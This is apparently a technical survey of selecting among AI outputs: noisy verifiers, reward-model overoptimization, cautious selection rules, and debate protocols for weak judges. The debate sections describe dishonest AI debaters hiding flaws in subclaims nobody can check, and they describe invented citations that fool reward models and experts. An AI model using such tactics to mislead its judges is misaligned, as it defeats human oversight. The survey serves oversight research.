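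Random errors are easier to produce in a controlled experiment than shared ones. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) had a small open model, OLMo-2-0425-1B, write 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A grader with access to the correct solutions then chose one answer per problem. With perfect grading, the chosen answer was right 77.2% of the time, which is also the coverage. Hou then flipped some verdicts at random, so that the grader accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones.

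| Verdicts flipped | Accuracy of best-of-32 | Gain that selection keeps | Gain that training keeps (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 57% | 91%, 106% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 14% | 61%, 83% |
| 50% | 21.1% | about 0% | not tested |

A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and the most common of the 32 answers was right 45.5% of the time. At a flip rate of 30%, choosing the most common answer would have been far more accurate than relying on the grader.

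These results are worse than the formula gives for the average problem because many of the problems are much harder than average. With $p$ at 0.209, the limit should be about 70% when 10% of verdicts are wrong and 38% when 30% are. But if the model solves a problem only 1% of the time, a grader that misjudges 10% of answers gives a limit of 8%. Easy problems cannot make up for this because their success rate was already high.

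The last column of the table shows the results when Hou used the same faulty grader to train the model instead of to choose its answers. (The 30% runs used a different set of test problems.) The training method compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same question. At a flip rate of ε, the average difference in score between right and wrong answers shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ times its original size, but the method rescales the scores, which restores the difference. The flips still add random noise, which training averages over thousands of answers. When the grader is used to select an answer, however, one false acceptance can decide the result.

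The experiment used a very small model and only one run with a perfect grader, so the percentages for training are rough. The tolerance also does not extend to systematic mistakes. When the grader checked only the format of an answer, selection was no better than a random pick, and training kept 16 to 30% of its gain. The model learned to produce the right format almost every time.

### When an answer passes only after many failures

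The rule that a late acceptance is as good as an early one assumes a fixed $p$. In practice, the difficulty of a question is unknown, and a long run of rejections suggests that the question is very hard.

Suppose the model solves half of the questions with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.01, and the verifier again has τ = 0.9 and $f=0.05$. If the first answer passes, the question is probably easy, and the answer is wrong only 14% of the time. If seven answers fail and the eighth passes, the question is probably hard, and the accepted answer is wrong 75% of the time, even though the verifier is the same.

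Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove a general version of this result and test it on mathematical problems. Their verifier compared only the final answer with a reference. Three reviewers with PhDs in mathematics then examined 300 accepted solutions without knowing how many attempts each problem had needed. They rejected 28% of the solutions to problems where the first accepted attempt was the first or second, 35% where it was the third or fourth, and 49% where it was the fifth to eighth. Two AI models reviewed larger samples, and their rejection rates followed the same trend but were much lower, between 7% and 24%.

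Many of these solutions had the right final number but faulty reasoning. In one, the model reached the correct value of 2.414 after several lines of meaningless algebra. This is harmless for a user who needs only the number, but a model trained on the solution may learn to guess.

Rao and colleagues found signs of this when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. Drawing 16 solutions per problem produced three times as many pairs as drawing two, but the average score on five benchmarks was slightly lower (20.7 compared with 21.7). False acceptances may not be the whole explanation, since Rao and colleagues also argue that learning from solutions the model rarely produces requires larger and less stable changes to the model.

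A pipeline that can make only a few trusted checks could use this pattern by first sending an expert the answers that were accepted only after many attempts. An even simpler precaution is to limit the number of attempts and leave the question unanswered if none passes.

### When the verifier should answer the question itself

A verifier that can recognize the right answer may also be able to produce it. In that case, part of the gain from best-of-n comes from using a better model, and the list of candidates may contribute little. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two effects on multiple-choice questions about videos. Qwen3.5-27B answers each question eight times, and a second model watches the video and picks one of the answers. The second model also answers the questions without seeing the candidates, and the difference between its two accuracies is the *selection increment*.

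| Benchmark and verifier | Majority vote | Verifier alone | Verifier selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass, Muse Spark 1.1 | 79.2% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| VRBench, Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.0% | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| Video-Holmes, Phi-3.5-Vision | 58.9% | 32.5% | 51.8% |
| Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9% | 54.1% | 62.0% |

On TempCompass, using the verifier to select among the candidates beats the majority vote by 8 points. But the verifier does slightly better when it answers on its own, so generating the candidates wastes computation. On VRBench, selection beats the verifier alone, but the majority vote beats both.

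On Video-Holmes, the weak Phi-3.5-Vision gains 19 points from seeing the candidates but still scores below the vote. A large gain can therefore simply mean that the verifier is bad at answering on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol gains less but has the best result, although its lead over the vote is not statistically significant under a stricter rule that counts only picks from the list. The list contained a correct answer for 78.8% of the questions, so even the strongest verifier missed many of the correct answers available to it.

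Coverage explains part of the pattern. A verifier should ignore the candidates if its own accuracy is higher than the coverage. Even when its accuracy is lower, plausible wrong candidates can mislead it. Weak verifiers also tend to make errors unrelated to the content. On another benchmark, Phi-3.5-Vision chose the first option up to 8 points more often than that option was correct, while for stronger verifiers the two rates differed by at most 1.4 points.

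Measuring all three accuracies on a few hundred questions with known answers would show which approach to use. The candidates matter most when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as when a program can test a solution it could not have found.

Filtering with a verifier can be less accurate than a majority vote when the verifier is no better than the model that wrote the answers. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had three small models answer grade-school problems four times each. The majority vote was right on 88.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell to 85.1% when each model checked its own answers, but rose to 93.5% when a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, checked them using the same instructions.

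They explain the difference using odds. In a development sample, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time. The odds of being correct differ by a factor of about 32, so a verifier's approval of the minority answer can justify overruling the majority only if the verifier's τ/f is larger than that. For models checking themselves, τ/f was 1.6, too low to overrule any majority. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 47.5.

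The checker did better on all three benchmarks when it could reason freely than when it had to quote the given facts and confirm each condition of the solution. On difficult entrance-exam problems, it reached 36.7% with free reasoning and 27.5% with the required procedure. Under that procedure, it approved fewer and fewer correct solutions as the problems got harder. Agrawal and colleagues did not test how well gpt-oss-120b would do by answering the original problems directly, so some of its advantage may come from solving them.

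### Checking claims that candidates share

So far, each verdict has come from a separate check. But answers to the same question often overlap. If four out of ten proofs rely on the same false lemma, checking that lemma once rules out all four.

*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses such overlaps to select among candidates. Its method breaks the candidates into claims that a verifier can check individually, such as which organ a medical scan shows. For each claim and candidate, it records +1 if the candidate asserts the claim, −1 if it denies it, and 0 if the claim is irrelevant to it. When the verifier confirms a claim, the score rises for every candidate that asserts it and falls for every candidate that denies it. Refuting a claim has the opposite effect.

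The method chooses the next claim to check by how much the verdict should improve the final choice, relative to the resources the check requires. Checking a claim on which all the leading candidates agree therefore does not help choose between them.

In the ideal case, checking shared claims instead of whole candidates greatly reduces the number of checks. Suppose $K$ candidates cover every combination of $\log_2 K$ yes-or-no claims, and exactly one candidate is right about all of them. With 64 candidates there are six claims, and checking each claim once identifies the right candidate. A verifier that can only judge whole candidates needs 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. In general, the number of checks grows with $\log_2 K$ for shared claims and in proportion to $K$ for whole candidates.

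Sharing verdicts across candidates is risky when the verifier is unreliable, because one false verdict about a claim can eliminate the right candidate along with many others. If 16 candidates differ on four claims and each verdict is independently right 90% of the time, all four verdicts are right only 66% of the time.

The method improved accuracy only slightly on real questions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidates per question and a larger model of the same family as the verifier. It was 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote, and the difference was statistically significant on only two sets. Checking randomly chosen claims worked about as well on three of the four sets.

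The verifier was poor at judging individual claims. Its ordinary verdicts on claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 means that a verdict carries no information about which candidate is right. Its verdicts on whole answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72. The many claim checks that a pipeline could run therefore provided little information. In many cases, there was also no correct candidate to select. On MedXpertQA-MM, which had the hardest questions, the majority vote was wrong 1,333 times, and in 706 of those cases none of the 16 candidates was correct.

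## Choosing the output that a learned reward model scores highest

Many tasks, such as writing a clear summary or giving helpful advice, have no automatic test that can accept or reject an answer. Developers therefore often have a reward model score every output, and best-of-n returns the one with the highest score. As the list of outputs grows, the success rate can rise at first and then fall, in bad cases almost to zero, whereas with an accept-or-reject verifier it levels off.

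### How a longer list can make the choice worse

Suppose a language model writes a good answer 10% of the time. A reward model gives good answers a score of 1 and almost all bad answers a score of 0. But one answer in 1,000 is bad and has some feature that the reward model overrates, such as an impressive but invented citation, so it gets a score of 2. Best-of-n returns a good answer only if the list contains at least one good answer and no overrated one, which happens with probability

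$$0.999^n-0.899^n.$$

| Outputs drawn | List has a good answer | List has an overrated answer | Best-of-n returns a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 65% |
| 44 | 99% | 4% | 95% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% | 63% | 37% |
| 5,000 | >99.9% | 99% | 0.7% |

Success peaks at $n=44$. By then the list almost always has a good answer, so further draws mainly raise the chance of finding an overrated one.

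An accept-or-reject verifier with the same weakness would accept both the good answers and the overrated ones. Good answers are 100 times as common, so a random pick from the accepted answers would be good 99% of the time, however long the list. Choosing the highest-scoring answer is worse because a single overrated answer in the list outscores every good one and is chosen.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. A random sample of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no overrated ones, in which case the reward model would look perfect.

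### How far best-of-n moves from the original model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model is a common measure of how strongly a pipeline has selected its outputs. For best-of-n, it is the average, over returned outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the original model.

If no two outputs have the same score, the divergence depends only on $n$. Let $u$ be the share of the model's outputs that score lower than a given output. For a single random output, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ outputs has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Best-of-n therefore makes an output of rank $u$ more likely by a factor of $nu^{n-1}$, which is never more than $n$. The average of $\ln u$ for the returned output is $-1/n$, so the average logarithm of the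 factor is

$$\ln n+(n-1)\left(-\frac1n\right)=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula gives a divergence of 1.84 for $n=16$ and 5.91 for $n=1{,}000$. For long lists, each tenfold increase in $n$ adds about 2.3. When a model often repeats itself, the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, a model that always wrote the same answer would have a divergence of zero for any $n$.

### The 2022 experiments on overoptimization

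The decline in true quality under strong selection is called *reward overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then used a proxy to select the highest-scoring answer from a set generated by a GPT-3 model, and scored that answer with the gold model.

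The gold score first rose with $n$ and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where α reflects the initial gain and β the damage from overoptimization. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak were at $n=16$, for example, the whole gain would be gone at about $n=4{,}200$. They chose the formula using lists of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on lists of up to 60,000, and it remained accurate.

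Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they were less prone to overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers changed little, since the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the ones in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may give high scores to answers that are far too long. Random noise in the scores cannot explain the decline. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in the score is then a real improvement, so selection is less effective but true quality keeps rising.

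The gold model stood in for human judges, and its errors may resemble those of the proxies. The experiment also leaves out cases where human judges prefer an answer that merely looks good. Where the peak fell for these GPT-3-era models therefore doesn't show what $n$ is safe for a current system.

### Why the loss can grow with √n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) derive limits on how much damage such errors can do in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They consider one prompt at a time and assume the $n$ outputs are independent draws from the original model. The true reward and the score both lie between 0 and some maximum $R_{\max}$. The reward model's error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between the score and the true reward on the original model's outputs. The loss is how far the true reward of the selected output falls below that of a better policy $\pi^*$, chosen for comparison.

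Their notion of coverage differs from the probability that a list contains a correct answer. It is a coefficient that measures how rarely the original model $\pi$ writes the outputs that $\pi^*$ would give:

$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives one particular answer and the original model gives it 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. A large $C$ means poor coverage.

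Best-of-$n$ makes no output more than $n$ times as likely. The mean squared error among the returned outputs is therefore at most $n\varepsilon^2$, so the average error is at most $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, which is the term that grows with $n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is 0.2 for $n=16$ and 0.5 for $n=100$.

Errors of about this size can occur. Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of outputs by 0.5 and scores the rest correctly. The mean squared error is $0.01\times0.5^2=0.0025$, so ε is 0.05. A list of 100 contains an overrated output 63% of the time, and if that output scores highest, its score is too high by 0.5.

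The full bound, without constants, is

$$\text{loss}\lesssim \frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

The bound holds once $n$ is at least a constant times $C\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$. As $n$ grows, the first part of the bound shrinks because the list is more likely to contain a good output, while the second part grows. With the best choice of $n$, the loss is on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for a fixed $C$, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot guarantee anything better. The lowest loss that any selection rule could guarantee is on the order of $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the other factors ignored, the two losses are about 0.046 and 0.01.

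Best-of-n has a better guarantee under the stronger assumption that $\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ is at most $C_\infty$ for *every* output $y$. With $n$ near $C_\infty\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, the loss is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C_\infty\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}\,\varepsilon$. If a question has one correct answer and $\pi^*$ always gives it, $C$ and $C_\infty$ are equal, so best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is nearly optimal. For open-ended tasks, $C_\infty$ can be far larger than $C$, and the guarantee may be useless.

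### A pessimistic selection rule

The weakness of best-of-n is that $n$ controls two things at once. Increasing it makes a good output more likely to be on the list, but also raises the limit on how strongly the pipeline can favour a rare, overrated output. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a rule that gives each output $y$ a weight based on its score $\hat r(y)$,

$$w(y)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

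The developer chooses β, which controls caution here and is unrelated to the β in the fitted curve above. The algorithm draws $n$ outputs, scores them and sets λ so that their average weight is 1. It then goes through a set of outputs in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more random output.

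In the earlier example, setting β to 0.1 gives a λ of about 0.02. Good answers have a weight of 9.8, overrated answers 19.8 and all other answers zero. Once drawn, an overrated answer is about twice as likely to be accepted as a good one, but good answers are 100 times as common, so the rule returns a good answer 98% of the time. Drawing more outputs does not reduce this rate. About one draw in twenty is accepted, so a list of 100 nearly always includes an accepted answer.

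The result depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5, the rule is so conservative that it returns a good answer only 28% of the time. At β = 0.001, only overrated answers have a positive weight.

Under the same assumptions as the general bound for best-of-n, the rule's loss is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt C\,\varepsilon+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Setting β to $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ gives a guarantee of $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The rule needs a list of at least about $R_{\max}\sqrt C/\varepsilon$ outputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, but a longer list does not weaken the guarantee. In practice a developer doesn't know $C$ or ε, so they have to tune β using trusted labels.

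Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on questions with checkable answers, using lists of up to 8,192 outputs from the small model Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K, with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic rule with its best β raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. This fits the theory, because a well-chosen $n$ already works well when answers are either right or wrong.

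### Less cautious rules

Later tests suggest that the pessimistic rule misses some real improvements. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared it with best-of-n on lists of up to 1,024 outputs, using several language models and reward models. As the lists grew, best-of-n typically improved and then declined. The pessimistic rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early, even where the reward model was reliable enough to justify more selection.

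Their own method adjusts its caution for each prompt, selecting more cautiously when many outputs score close to the maximum and more aggressively when high scores are rare. It reached higher peak accuracy than the pessimistic rule, without the decline seen with best-of-n. However, its estimate of how the top scores are distributed can be unreliable with fewer than 50 outputs.

Another approach lowers the scores only of unusual outputs. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. A large prediction error indicates that an answer is unusual, so the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the score. The table shows accuracy at the best $n$ and at $n=512$ for answers from a 3-billion-parameter model.

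| Benchmark | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline, although Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on GSM8K questions. But on the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave the best results. Much of the improvement on those benchmarks therefore came from relying less on a poor reward model. The method could also reject an excellent answer because it is unusual.

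Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a much simpler rule that picks at random from a fixed top share of the scored outputs. In the example above, picking from the top tenth would return a good answer 99% of the time, however long the list. With a share of 0.1%, nearly every answer the rule returned would be overrated.

Their theory measures success and error differently. It measures success by the *win rate*, the probability that the chosen output is truly better than a random output from the original model, and the reward model's error by how often it ranks two random outputs wrongly. Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, though its win rate still declines when $n$ is too large. The pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues can do far worse by this measure.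 However, the win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss, so the average true reward is more relevant for rare but severe failures.

### How large n should be

The safe length of the list depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives this from a simple model in which the true rewards of different outputs are independent draws from a bell curve. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ outputs and gives no information about any others. The best of $2M$ draws is about $\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$ standard deviations above the average, so no selection rule can beat the average by more than that.

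In this model, the divergence should grow roughly like $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Since the divergence of best-of-n is about $\ln n-1$, the best $n$ grows roughly in proportion to $M$. The gain in true reward grows much more slowly, roughly like $\sqrt{\ln M}$, so a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a design like that of Gao and colleagues, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and lists of up to 8,192 outputs. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the test hardly distinguishes the two logarithmic forms. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels, though labels corrupted on purpose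 could do more damage.

A developer can also use logged data to choose $n$. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) describes a method that estimates how well each candidate value would perform. One version calculates a lower confidence limit on the improvement over a single output and picks the $n$ with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, it sets $n$ to 1. The limits hold for all the candidate values at once, which matters because the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too optimistic. The guarantee that the chosen $n$ does no worse than a single output is asymptotic, so it may not hold for a small dataset.

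### Passing on one output or several

A pipeline can pass the top $k$ outputs to a trusted verifier instead of returning only the top-scored one. In the example with $n=1{,}000$, the top output is good 37% of the time, but the top five include a good one 99.6% of the time, because 1,000 outputs rarely include five or more overrated ones. At $n=10{,}000$ there are ten overrated outputs on average, and the top five include a good one only 3% of the time. Giving the verifier a short list therefore allows a larger $n$, but $n$ still needs a limit.

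Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove a general version of this result. When a pipeline passes on the top $k$ outputs by score, the worst-case loss can still grow like $\sqrt{n/k}\,\varepsilon$. Their alternative first discards answers that appear rarely among the $n$ samples, then passes on the $k$ remaining answers with the highest scores. Its loss is at most on the order of

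$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\sqrt{C/k}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the reward model's error on the correct answer. The loss no longer grows with $n$, and quadrupling $k$ halves the second part. The proof assumes that there is exactly one correct answer and that $n$ is at least on the order of $C$, up to logarithms. The method suits mathematical problems with a short final answer, but not essays, since two essays are almost never identical.

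For essays and other free text, a pipeline could send the verifier a few outputs picked at random from the top-scoring tenth. In the example, each would be good 99% of the time, so even two would almost always include a good one.

The better choice depends mainly on how much checking it takes to select an output. Reading five outputs takes up to five checks per prompt, which is impractical for a chatbot that answers millions of questions. Its developer can instead use a limited number of trusted labels to set $n$ or the level of caution, then return one output per prompt. When there are few prompts and a bad answer could do serious harm, passing several outputs to an expert is safer, because the result no longer depends on a single output that the reward model may have overrated.

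The expert may make the same mistakes as the reward model, particularly if the model learned from similar people's judgments. For example, an invented citation that earns a high score may also convince a hurried expert. The developer should measure the expert's false acceptance rate on high-scoring outputs, because the rate on randomly chosen outputs could be much lower.

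## Letting AI debaters argue for rival answers before a weaker judge

An expert choosing among several answers may have to read each one closely, and a long proof or a large change to a program can take days to check. Debate is a way to make the choice faster. Two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and each gains by showing the judge where the other is wrong. Ideally, the judge has to settle only the point in dispute.

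### The protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. One agent's win is the other's loss, so training pushes each to win as often as it can.

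One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose debater A claims there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are really 172. A must say how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures have to add up to 173. It might say 97 up to 512 and 76 above. The second figure is one too high, so debater B points to the upper half. A has to split that half in the same way, and B again picks the part with the error. After ten splits only one number is left, which A counts as prime and B does not. The judge has checked ten small sums and now tests that number. For a range of a billion numbers, the judge would check about 30 sums and still test only one number.

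Arguments in ordinary language can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large change to a program. The dispute narrows to one function, then to one call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

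A debate between two rival answers selects from a list of two, and a knockout tournament extends this to longer lists. Ten candidates take nine debates, since each debate eliminates one. The work of selecting still grows in proportion to the length of the list, as it does with other separate checks, but each check can be far smaller. But errors accumulate over the rounds. With eight candidates, the right answer has to win three debates, and a judge who is right 90% of the time picks it in all three only 73% of the time.

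Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training, where the verdict serves as the reward. After training, a developer can use an agent's opening answer without holding a debate. The developer can also train a reward model on human verdicts and use it to judge most of the debates.

In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it recognized 59.4% of digits. Two agents that saw the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest agent had to name its digit at the start. When the dishonest agent did not have to name a digit and won if the judge made any mistake, the honest agent won only 74.4% of the time. Fixing the rival answers in advance therefore makes the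 judge's task much easier.

### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much a weak judge could learn from a debate. The judge is an algorithm, $H$, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Debater A argues that the answer to question $q$ is yes, and B argues that it is no. A can force a win if

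$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\quad H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1.$$

In words, A has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever B replies, A has a further statement, and so on until the judge decides for A. With a single statement and no opponent, the judge can handle only questions whose answers come with a short, easily checked proof (the class NP). With a polynomial number of turns, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

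The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge applies $H$ without error. It does not show that training finds perfect play or that a person can do the judge's job. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, and for real debates they rely on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

An honest debater with limited computing power might lose to a liar. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this by having one debater write out its whole argument. The other names one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than it takes to carry out the argument, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

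The method also allows for disagreement among people. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, A might exclude a study and predict that three quarters of raters would see a clear flaw in it. If B objects, raters look at the study, and A wins the point if the actual share is close to three quarters. For the guarantee to hold, small errors in such predictions must not add up to a large error in the conclusion. If a small change in the predictions can change the probability of the conclusion by at most $K$ times as much, the number of ratings needed is proportional to $K^2$. Even when $K$ is 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

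Debate still requires a complete written argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end, and those people must not be consistently wrong about any of its steps. The 2023 paper leaves open the case of a systematically mistaken judge.

### Subclaims that nobody can answer

The prime-counting debate does not require a complete written argument, because A gives details only for the part that B challenges. But B has to know which half contains the error. B cannot always tell, and a dishonest debater can exploit this.

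Suppose $x$ is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that $x$ is not prime, but no known practical method on an ordinary computer finds its factors. A still claims that $x$ is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten intervals, and says that none contains a factor. At least one of the ten subclaims is false, but B cannot tell which, so A can survive every challenge. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

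In the prover-estimator protocol, A, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. B, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead gives a probability that each subclaim is true. A then picks a subclaim and says whether B's probability is too high or too low. A's reward depends on how far off the probability was and whether A named the right direction.

If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, B can give each a 10% chance of being false. A will probably pick a true one, for which B's estimate is off by only 0.1. If A hides the flaw again one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01. A therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it cannot find. More generally, the estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low while using a limited multiple of the prover's computation. That multiple rises steeply with the number of subclaims per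 level, increasing by a factor of about 80 million from two subclaims to ten.

An honest prover can lose too, because B can assign low probabilities to many true subclaims. The guarantee for honest provers requires *stability*, which means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof is less stable because one false step invalidates it, so ρ is 10 if a level has ten steps. The protocol may reject a correct argument if every efficient way of breaking it down is unstable.

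The proven reward for honesty is also small. With $d$ levels, it is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is 1/4,096 when $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$. The estimator's errors must be even smaller for the reward to stand out from them. The main theorem has also changed since 2025. Three researchers found an error in the original definition of stability, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 version that corrects it.

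### Debate, criticism and consultancy

Researchers use the word "debate" for set-ups that give the judge different tasks.

| Set-up | Who argues | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between rivals | Two agents, each for its own answer | Which answer is better |
| Criticism | One agent proposes an answer and another assesses it | Whether to accept the answer |
| Consultancy | One adviser, for one answer | Whether to believe the adviser |

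A debate between rivals always returns one of the two answers, even if both are wrong. When a critic instead challenges a single answer, the judge can reject it. In consultancy, only one adviser argues to the judge, so nobody has a reason to point out the adviser's mistakes. Experimenters often assign the adviser a wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers, which makes the comparison with debate fairer.

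A lone adviser can be safe if the judge relies on checks and ignores eloquence. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a user who accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. They also allow for user mistakes. In one example, an organizer checks an AI-written conference schedule that violates one of its 100 requirements. An organizer who picks requirements at random must check 95 of them for a 95% chance of finding the violation. If a critic that has found the violation points to it, the organizer needs only one check. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores how far single-prover protocols can replace two debaters when the task depends on human judgment.

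The first experiments with language models mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story and the judge could not. Debate helped judges more than consultancy did, and human judges did better than AI judges in every set-up. Some of the benefit probably came from the debaters quoting the hidden story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks, including mathematics and programming, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

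### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this harder case. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the set-up they call debate, a critic based on the stronger model also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. They compared debate with a baseline called open consultancy. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check.

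The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solved alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
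| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points |

A simpler prompt for the judge halved the first gain, to 7.3 points. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected correct answers about as often as before. A pipeline that draws many samples benefits more from fewer false acceptances than from fewer false rejections, because false acceptances limit its success.

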